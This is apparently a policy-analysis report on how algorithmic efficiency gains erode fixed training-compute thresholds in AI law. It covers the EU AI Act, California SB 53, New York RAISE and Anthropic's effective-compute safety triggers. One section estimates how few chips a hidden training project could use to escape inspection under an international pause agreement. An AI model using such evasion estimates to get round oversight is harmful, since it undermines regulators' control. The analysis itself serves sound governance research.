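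Small differences in loss call for extra caution, because training choices can change the loss without changing the finished model much. Kaplan's examples, as summarised by 机器之心, include how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, additional training objectives, and mismatches between the formats of the test and training data. Such effects could plausibly account for a gap of 0.002, like the one between GPT-4o and o3, but a fall from about 0.90 to 0.76 is much harder to explain this way.

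The backlog explanation, combined with some exaggeration from the way OpenAI measured the loss, fits the evidence best so far. On this explanation, the 2026 models departed from the earlier trend because of both better recipes and larger runs, and only the better recipes are algorithmic progress. A plot of loss against date can't separate the two causes, and a time-indexed fit that assumed steady progress would place the plateau models below its trend and the 2026 models above it.

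### Models with similar loss and different scores

When two base models have the same loss on the same text, a difference in their final scores probably comes from something after pretraining. The companies published enough losses and scores for several such comparisons. The last two columns of the table show the increase in compute that would have produced each gain in score. The first of these columns uses the pooled slope that Cunningham and colleagues used, 6.5 ECI points per factor of e in compute. The second uses 4.5 points, which is roughly what Ho and colleagues' within-family slope implies.

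| Comparison | Pretraining loss | AECI | Equivalent compute, 6.5 points | Equivalent compute, 4.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 → 0.279 | 130 → 140.5 | 5× | 10× |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 0.904 → 0.904 | 127 → 142.5 | 11× | 31× |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 0.904 → 0.902 | 127 → 149 | 30× | 130× |
| GPT-4.5 to o3 | 0.876 → 0.902 | 137 → 149 | 6× | 14× |
| Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 | 0.250 → 0.248 | 169.9 → 174.6 | 2× | 3× |

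A model known as Claude 3.6 Sonnet came between Claude 3.5 and 3.7, had the same loss as both, and scored 133. The three models appeared within eight months. They would probably form a nearly vertical column on a chart of score against pretraining compute, since equal losses from the same laboratory at about the same time suggest similar pretraining runs. A curve with compute as its only input couldn't account for the differences in score within that column.

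Anthropic calculated these scores itself, but its scores for o1 and o3 are close to the public ones. Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1 on the ordinary ECI, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5 for o3. A two-point disagreement hardly affects a gain of more than 20 points. Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configurations.

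The equivalent-compute columns reflect more than algorithmic efficiency, because reinforcement learning also uses training compute and reasoning models use more compute on each answer. But extra training compute is unlikely to explain o3's whole gain. On a line with a slope of 4.5 points, that gain would have required OpenAI to train o3 with around 130 times GPT-4o's training compute, nearly all of it in post-training. Most of the gain more plausibly came from a new method that works differently from pretraining. A fit that treats a FLOP of reinforcement learning as equal to a FLOP of pretraining will show that gain as a sudden jump in efficiency.

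GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so ranking the two models by loss would put them in the wrong order. Compared with GPT-4o, which was also not a reasoning model, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss and scored 10 points higher, as expected from a larger pretraining run. With a slope of 4.5 points, a 10-point gain corresponds to about nine times as much effective compute.

Whether GPT-4.5 was a disappointment therefore depends on which trend line it is compared with. It continued the usual improvement with scale among non-reasoning models, but it falls below a pooled line that includes o3 and later models, because that line also contains the gains from reasoning.

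Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute. In the loss series, the later GPT-5.2 still had a loss close to GPT-4's, so GPT-5 probably started from a weaker base model than GPT-4.5 and gained its advantage in post-training.

### Why the capability index has no matching bend

If loss tracks some part of intelligence, capability scores should also have risen faster in 2026. According to Techkoll, METR found no break at that time in either the ECI or its own capability index, the MCI. OpenAI's published models allow a rough check of the mismatch. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the capability score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the 0.141 fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added 50 points, even without better post-training. The actual gain was 27 points.

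On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich published a short research note with a possible explanation. They suggest that models differ both in the quality of their base model and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. The ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so improving either can raise the score. Loss reflects only the base model, and overfeed.news reports that OpenAI has said chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity.

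One hypothesis, from a METR note, is that OpenAI's progress may have shifted from one source to another. From 2024 to 2025, its models became much better at using long answers while their losses stayed flat. In 2026 the base models improved quickly, and if gains from longer answers slowed at the same time, total progress could have continued at a steady rate. This fits the similar-loss comparisons well, but its weakness is that one source would have had to slow down just as the other sped up, which would be a coincidence. METR also reviews such notes less than its reports. Comparing old and new models under the same limit on output tokens would test the hypothesis directly.

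The index may also understate the improvement. Pachocki's post, as overfeed.news summarises it, links a loss of about 0.76 to groundbreaking results in mathematics. Solving problems that nobody had solved before does little to raise an index built from benchmarks with known answers. Both explanations could be partly right, and under either one, researchers cannot convert loss into capability at a fixed rate.

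The capability indices show an earlier break, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier advanced by 14 points a year after September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models on four measures of capability, then tested how well each curve predicted later models. On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times faster.

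The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which may be why training for long reasoning and tool use helped less. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change in the trend. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply because computers can check the answers. A curve fitted to those subjects may exaggerate how far models in general have departed from the old trend.

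In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist argued that the 2024 acceleration at the frontier came from OpenAI, with no matching change at Anthropic. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. Each company had one speed-up of roughly the same size, which could mean that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic later. The more common interpretation of the second speed-up is that AI coding agents had begun to accelerate research.

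The data are sparse, and the Claude Sonnet scores complicate the argument. They rose 10.5 points in eight months, or nearly 16 points a year, which is about as fast as the reasoning frontier, and they did so well before late 2025. But nostalgebraist's point still applies to pooled trends. If laboratories adopt the same method a year apart, the combined frontier can seem to accelerate twice, and a date term shared by all developers would spread both jumps over the whole industry.

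### Internal models and release dates

A time-indexed fit normally dates each model by its release, although the developer finished the training recipe earlier. Anthropic's disclosures give an idea of the lag. In November 2026, its strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the AECI, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Released models had gained 4.7 points from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.1 in August, or about 2.4 a month. At that pace, the internal model was about three months ahead.

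A constant lag would not affect the estimated rate of progress, because it shifts every date by the same amount. But if the lag had grown by three months over three years, the fit would spread three years of progress over 39 months and understate the yearly rate by about 8%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Anthropic's internal model from August had a loss of 0.238 and a score of 175.8. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released later, had a similar loss of 0.237 but scored 3.6 points more. Improvements outside pretraining evidently continued in 2026, even while base models were getting better.

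### A score above trend because of more compute

Google DeepMind gives compute a larger role in its account of Gemini 4 Argon. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company reported in October that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and greater organisational investment.

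The trend here is a line of capability against time, so a model can be above it simply because it is larger. The same model may still fall below a pooled line of capability against compute. In the worked example, the year-2 model with ten times the frontier's compute is 0.39 units above the frontier's trend over time but 0.45 units below the pooled compute line.

Google's explanation therefore doesn't conflict with Kaplan's. Extra compute can lift one company's model above its own trend while better methods account for most of another company's gains. Google also names two causes, so its explanation is evidence that compute helped but doesn't show how much. A researcher would need the size of Gemini 4 Argon's training run to place the model on an older compute line, and would need a smaller model trained with the same recipe to estimate k from Argon.

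## What a fixed compute threshold captures as efficiency improves

One practical reason to write a compute threshold into law is that developers can estimate training compute before a run starts, whereas nobody can test a model's capability until the model exists. But the threshold stays fixed while algorithmic progress reduces the compute that each capability requires.

### The thresholds and what counts toward them

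| Law | Threshold | What counts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 floating-point operations | Cumulative training compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | The original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | In force since January 2026 |
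| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California's | Same as California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Training compute | Signed in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |

Under EU law, a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore systemic risk, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

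The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, which the Commission says include loss of control over the model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* puts the maximum fine at 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million.

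In California, a developer's duties depend on its revenue as well as its training compute. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires any developer that has trained a model above 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report with each new model of that size and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Such a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

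New York's definitions repeat California's almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026), and its publishing duties are nearly the same (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, which takes effect in 2027.

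President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold into US policy. It required developers to tell the federal government about training runs of that size and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order, but the state laws still use the threshold.

The EU and the state laws count compute differently. The EU's definition, as the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes it, covers only floating-point operations, so a developer that trained with integer arithmetic would have less compute counted toward the threshold in the EU than in California. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic data, which the state laws don't mention.

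None of these lists includes the compute that trained a teacher model. If a developer distilled DeepSeek-R1, the EU would count the compute for generating the text but not the far larger amount that trained R1. New York's bill, as published by the State Senate, also covered models made by distillation. So did the version the governor signed in December 2025, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The governor signed amendments in March 2026, and the amended definition has no distillation clause.

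### How far the required compute falls

Suppose that some capability takes C₀ FLOP to reach when a law is passed, and that the catch-up rate is G, meaning the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of G each year. After t years,

compute needed = C₀ / G^t

and the time until the requirement falls to some lower amount C₁ is

t = log(C₀ / C₁) / log(G)

The table applies these formulas to a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP.

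| Catch-up rate | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6× a year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| 10× a year | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 year |

At any of these rates, a capability that first appeared at the American threshold comes within reach of developers below the European one within about two years.

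The catch-up rate is the right one here because a threshold stops covering a capability once anybody can train a model that has it with less compute than the threshold, by any method. Gains from distilling somebody else's model would mislead a laboratory forecasting its own progress at the frontier, but a regulator needs to include them, since the student model can be just as dangerous wherever its abilities came from. Catch-up studies usually leave out the teacher's compute, which makes them a poor measure of the total compute a capability requires, but the state laws leave it out too.

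The fastest published catch-up rates should not be extended over several years, because most of Scher's trend lines cover a year or less. At 60× a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would need only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP three years later. It is hard to believe that less than a 600th of the compute used for GPT-3 would be enough. A rate estimated over several years is safer for projections that long.

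Even the slowest rate in the table is a problem for a threshold meant as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using the threshold to identify potentially risky models, then using evaluations to inform what safety measures they need. If the threshold flags a harmless model, the evaluation can clear it. Missing a risky model is a bigger problem, because a model below the threshold may never be evaluated. Efficiency gains increase the number of risky models that fall below the threshold.

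### More developers reach old capabilities, and the largest reach new ones

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two consequences of efficiency gains. They start from an investment of i dollars. The price-performance of hardware, f_h, determines how many operations the money buys, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, determines how well the resulting model performs:

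performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so a given performance costs less each year (the access effect) and a given investment buys better performance (the performance effect). On a chart with dollars in place of FLOP, the access effect is the shift to the left and the performance effect is the upward shift.

Their example has three groups: large developers trying to advance the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with small ones. As efficiency improves, the large developers reach a given capability first, followed by the companies with moderate budgets, then the individuals and academics. By then, the large developers have moved on to something better.

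Using numbers from the worked example, suppose that the large, moderate and small developers have fixed budgets of 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP, and that Capability X takes 10^26 FLOP at first but 6-fold less each year. The moderate developer reaches X after 1.3 years and the small one after 2.6 years. With a within-family slope k of 0.168, the large developer stays 0.77 units ahead of the small one. If the large developer instead increases its compute 4.5-fold each year, its lead grows to about 1.4 units by the time the small developer reaches X.

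A threshold just below 10^26 FLOP would cover only the large developer for the whole period. That is useful as long as the worst risks come from new capabilities. Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". But the threshold would not address the risks from X once the other developers had it. Pilz and colleagues expect attackers to have a lasting advantage in some fields, such as biotechnology, so the large developer's better models might not protect people from misuse of X.

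They also note an exception to the rule that large developers reach new capabilities first. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, at most a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, and any general compute threshold would be far too high to cover them.

Hardware progress has the opposite effect on a FLOP threshold. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the price-performance of machine-learning chips doubles about every two years, so a run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly 30% less each year and more developers can afford one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028, up from one in early 2023. Over time, a fixed threshold can therefore cover more models while also missing more models with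 any given capability.

Which of these failures is worse depends on the law's purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the EU's condition as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. By that standard, a model that matches GPT-4 no longer needs to be covered, and the main problem with a fixed threshold is that it will eventually include many ordinary models. SB 53 similarly aims to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but it defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, such as contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. A model that can do that doesn't become safer because better models exist. The legislature found that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation.

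### Choosing a threshold from a pooled fit

A legislator who wants duties to begin at a certain level of capability has to convert that level into FLOP. If the conversion relied on a single fit that pools models from different years, the threshold would be wrong at nearly every date.

In year 2 of the steady frontier example, the best model scores 2.10. The legislator wants to cover models that score 2.94 or more, and the pooled line predicts that score at 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The next table shows what happens if compute keeps growing and methods keep improving at their usual rates.

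| Year | Score of a model trained with 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP | Compute needed to score 2.94 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.49 | 3.0 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 5.2 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 3.38 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

The threshold matches the target score only briefly, about halfway through year 3, when the frontier crosses it. Before then, it would capture models weaker than intended. Afterwards, models can reach the target score with less compute than the threshold, and the score of a model trained at the threshold rises by about 0.30 units every year.

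The pooled line overstates how much compute alone improves capability, so it also exaggerates the capability gap between models at two different thresholds. It places a model trained with a tenth of the frontier's compute about 18 months behind the frontier, but the true gap is about eight months if both developers use current methods. A legislator who raised the threshold tenfold to exempt weaker models would exempt much stronger ones than the line implies.

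The error is worse if compute growth slows. Suppose frontier compute only doubles each year after year 2, while methods improve as before. The frontier model then reaches a score of 2.94 in about two years with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the most advanced model has the capability that worried the legislator and is still exempt. By the time the frontier model crosses 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three years after the law was passed, it scores about 3.5.

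### Models above and below the thresholds

Estimates for several well-known models show that the thresholds are now a poor guide to capability. The ranges for gpt-oss-120b and for the two GPU-hour comparisons from Sanderson and colleagues assume that the chips ran at 30% to 50% of their peak speed.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Over 10^25 | 10^25 |
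| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 3 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 3 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^24 | Neither |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 2 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^24 | Neither |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Sep 2025 | 3.8 × 10^24 | Neither |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2026 | 3 × 10^23 to 8 × 10^23 | Neither |
| Most 2026 Claude models | 2026 | Under 10^26 | 10^25 at most |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | Perhaps 3 × 10^26 | Perhaps both |

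Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold, while DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, is below it. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips to train Llama. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million on H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China, and its model performed as well or better. Sanderson and colleagues mention that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but the true total would have to be at least twice as high to bring the model over the threshold.

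The change since GPT-4 is much larger. Pilz and colleagues identify GPT-4 as the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and it scored 21.5 on the Artificial Analysis index that Scher used. Two and a half years later, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 with less than half the compute that triggers the EU's presumption. The best models scored 73 a few months after that, so DeepSeek's model was much closer to the frontier than to GPT-4 despite being below both thresholds.

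Scher's trend line for a score of 20 starts with GPT-4 and falls about 150-fold by July 2025, to roughly 10^23 FLOP. The Commission considers a model that can generate language to be general-purpose if its training compute exceeds that amount. In just over two years, the compute needed for a GPT-4-level score fell from the EU's highest threshold to its lowest. Longer reasoning and training on similar questions explain part of this drop, and the index doesn't test for dangerous abilities, so the compute needed for those may have fallen more slowly.

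It is harder to tell which recent closed models used more than 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5 probably did, but outside estimates of its compute range from about 2 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^27. For Claude, the best available guesses come from Vladimir Nesov, a commenter replying to backslashN. He thinks Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10^26 FLOP, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. His revised guess for the Opus 4 models is about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter. By the rule of thumb, their pretraining took about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and below California's.

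If he is right, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 because of its largest models, and it must maintain its safety framework. But the law requires transparency reports and incident reports only for models above 10^26 operations. Smaller models are exempt, including some that advanced the frontier, although the law encourages incident reports for them.

According to 机器之心, Anthropic's figure covers a single training run, so the legal count could still be higher. SB 53 adds the compute of later training to that of the model it builds on. Two successive runs of 6 × 10^25 FLOP would each be under the threshold, but the resulting model would count as 1.2 × 10^26. Nesov suspects that both Anthropic and OpenAI keep pretraining existing models. Whether SB 53 covers a particular Claude model may therefore depend on which earlier models it was built on, and Anthropic hasn't published that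 history.

### Can inspectors still verify an agreement through compute?

Anthropic's disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements to slow AI development, many of which would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for these proposals. One of them, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model takes less than 10^26 FLOP to train, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than the plan assumes.

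Nesov replied that the statement covers only most of the year's models, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the methods discovered since are 3 times as efficient. Matching Fable 5 would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching its successor, Fable 5.2, would take more.

At 40% of peak speed, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so completing a 10^26 FLOP training run in that time takes about 29,000 of them. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding a facility that large. If the compute needed for the same capability fell 6-fold each year, the run would take about 4,800 chips after one year, 800 after two and 130 after three, and a cluster of 130 chips would be very hard to find.

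Nesov's reply is therefore convincing about the present but much less so about an agreement meant to last for many years. The time available is

t = ln(C₀ / C_hidden) / ln(G)

where C_hidden is the largest training run that could escape detection. If a capability turns out to need a third of the compute that negotiators assumed, the time shrinks by ln(3) / ln(G), which is one year at a catch-up rate of 3× and about seven months at 6×. This loss happens once, however long the agreement was supposed to last.

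Another commenter in the thread, 2001zhaozhao, pointed out that the disclosure may also mean algorithmic advances are easier to find than people thought, and concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed and that a pause could not last as long. Faster algorithmic progress would do more damage to a long agreement, because a higher G shortens the whole period in proportion. In the earlier example of outsiders who increasingly overestimated compute, correcting the error raised the estimated efficiency gain from 4.1× to 5.9× a year. If C₀ is 100 times C_hidden, that correction shortens the period from 3.3 years to 2.6.

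The rate might also change under an agreement. Catch-up depends partly on large developers running experiments and training teacher models, and both would slow if the agreement restricted their compute. Some gains also appear mainly in large runs, which a hidden project couldn't carry out. But publishing every advance would spare the hidden project the work of discovering it. Anthropic's bound excludes the experiments behind each recipe, so it comes closest to the compute actually needed by someone who can copy the recipe, as Plan A would allow.

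Some forms of verification don't depend on the size of a training run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute between serving customers, safety research and improving capabilities, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then shift compute away from capabilities research. A limit on capabilities research would still apply if training became more efficient, because it would cover all the compute used to improve capabilities, including experiments. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. But an audit would not find a hidden project, because it covers only the companies that submit to it.

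## Ways to adjust or replace a fixed threshold

A legislature can keep a compute threshold useful by changing the number over time, but it has to choose what the changes should hold constant. To keep covering the same capability, the threshold must fall as fast as training becomes more efficient:

T(t) = T₀ / G^t

T₀ is the original threshold, G is the catch-up rate and t is the time in years. To keep covering roughly the same number of models, the threshold must instead follow the largest training runs:

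T(t) = f × C_max(t)

C_max(t) is the compute of the largest run up to time t, and f is a fixed fraction, such as one tenth. Every threshold in the table starts at 10^26 FLOP. The figures are based on the assumption that each year methods become 6 times more efficient and the largest run grows 4.5-fold, roughly as in the worked example. The costs are based on the assumption that an H100 rents for $2 an hour at the start and that the price-performance of chips doubles every two years.

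| | Fixed threshold | Falls with efficiency | Follows the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Year 1 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| Year 2 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^27 |
| Year 3 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 9.1 × 10^27 |
| Rise in score of a model at the threshold by year 3 | 0.89 units | 0 | 1.65 units |
| Cost of a run at the threshold in year 3 (about $140 million in year 0) | $50 million | $230,000 | $4.5 billion |

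A threshold that falls as algorithms become more efficient soon covers training runs that a university department could afford. The legislature would also have to guess the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency improves 6× a year and the law lowers the threshold by only 3× a year, the threshold is 8 times too high after three years, and the error doubles every year.

Anthropic has proposed a single cut to the threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the company saw 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. He said relying on the higher figure alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. He expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

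A tenfold cut would not restore the capability level that 10^26 FLOP represented when President Biden signed his executive order in October 2023. Even at a catch-up rate of 3× a year, the same capability would take only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2026. Limiting the cut to large developers would, however, avoid most of the burden on small ones.

A threshold that follows the largest training run keeps the regulator's workload steadier than a fixed one. Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models would be trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date, and their median was 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. But developers keep their compute secret, so a company might not know before training whether its model would be covered. Outside estimates of GPT-4.5's compute differ so much that a threshold at a tenth of it could be anywhere from 2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26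 FLOP. A single very large run would also raise the threshold for every developer.

A frontier-relative threshold also depends on the most capable models using the most compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that a developer with no limits on its internal research could stay at the frontier without training a model above 10^26 FLOP. If its competitors kept increasing their training compute, the threshold would eventually rise enough to exempt this developer, even though it was still among the most capable.

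### Effective compute as a trigger

Lowering a compute threshold by a factor of G each year is equivalent to setting a fixed limit on effective compute. If C is training compute, T₀ is the initial threshold and t is the number of years elapsed, then C > T₀ / G^t means the same as C × G^t > T₀. This approach applies the same efficiency gain to every developer, but GPT-5's methods gave it an advantage over Grok 4 equivalent to about 11× more compute. A trigger based on each developer's own efficiency gain would account for such differences.

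Anthropic has used a trigger of this kind internally. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every 4× increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements made after pretraining. The company later lengthened the three-month interval to six months because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly.

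Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used the 4× figure to decide when a model needed a comprehensive assessment. In a short preliminary check, Anthropic compared the model with the last one that had been comprehensively assessed. It would run a new comprehensive assessment if automated tests in risk-relevant domains showed at least a 4× increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The second condition used calendar time because Anthropic had no good way to measure those improvements.

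Anthropic planned to measure the increase with perplexity on relevant subjects such as biology and coding, but described the choice of method as an open research question. Under the simple scaling law from earlier, in which b is the exponent on compute, effective compute has grown by a factor of

K = (old loss / new loss)^(1/b)

If the scaling exponent b is 0.05, a 4× increase in effective compute corresponds to a 6.7% fall in loss. The same fall would correspond to a 2.7× increase if b were 0.07 and a 5.7× increase if b were 0.04, so a small difference in the estimate of b can affect whether a model needs testing.

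In the worked example, effective compute grows 4× about every five months, while raw compute takes 11 months to grow that much. The trigger would therefore prompt tests about twice as often as a 4× rule for raw compute. But a measure based on pretraining loss misses gains made after pretraining, such as those between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Those models came out eight months apart, so the calendar condition would still have prompted tests.

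Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, centres on regular Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of the company's models and its precautions against them. It also applies the idea of effective compute to the pace of progress, in a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. A model can meet this threshold if capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and automation plausibly explains much of the speedup.

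Anthropic gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow 3× over some period, for a total of 9×. Doubling the rate of progress would raise the total to about 81× over the same period. If compute still grew 3×, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27×, which is three times its usual growth on a log scale. Cotra (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026) estimates that efficiency gains would have to accumulate about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double.

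Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, because METR found that the company's capability score rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

### Could a regulator check the multiplier?

A regulator can check raw compute against chip-hours, electricity use and cloud bills. To check effective compute, it also needs to know how well an older training recipe would have performed at the new scale. The developer might have to train several models with the old recipe to estimate this, and the estimate would still be an extrapolation unless the developer repeated the full run.

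The answer changes with scale, as in the LSTM experiments, and with the task, as in the distillation of DeepSeek-R1. The law would also need a fixed reference model. Anthropic could compare each model with the last one it had assessed, but a company that could reset its own reference might make many small increases without ever reaching a legal limit on the total. A fixed reference avoids this, but an old model may score so close to chance on modern tests that the comparison means little.

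Developers would also have an incentive to choose the test and exponent that gave the smallest increase, and to keep the recipes behind the figure secret. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact this information from the published review, and METR could disclose whether it had done so. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A regulator would need similar access to every developer and might still find the question hard to settle.

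Without such access, it would depend on the companies' own figures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raises this concern about Anthropic's current policy, whose Risk Reports make the company more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting. A company can therefore reasonably use effective compute to schedule its own tests, but it is a poor basis for a legal duty that the company may want to avoid.

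### Raw compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends raw compute as a first filter before capability tests. Compute is known before training, outsiders can verify it, and a developer can't easily reduce it without making the model worse. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

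Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues against relying on fixed compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She thinks the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for them to work, partly because many improvements need little or no extra training compute. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale.

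One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that much smaller models with 8 billion parameters soon outperformed. One of these, Llama 3 8B, had 22 times fewer parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the usual rule of thumb, it therefore took about 5 times less compute. This is still a large reduction for models released about seven months apart, and it supports Hooker's point that thresholds become outdated quickly, though parameter counts overstate the change.

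Heim and Koessler accept that algorithmic progress weakens the link between compute and risk. They propose revising the threshold regularly and using evaluations to correct its errors. The threshold might have to fall as training becomes more efficient, or rise if society becomes better protected against a particular capability. Hooker recommends combining other measures of risk with a threshold that adjusts automatically to the distribution of recent models.

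A risky model below the threshold can go untested because nobody is required to evaluate it. Hooker's adjustable threshold has the same gap if it depends only on compute, because a small, efficient model would remain below it. Her other measures of risk would be needed to identify that model. Raw compute still works as an early signal that a developer is attempting something unusually large, but some other criterion has to trigger testing for models below the threshold.

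### Powers to revise the law

Article 51 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a set period, normally three months. The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for changing the threshold. It was still 10^25 in December 2026.

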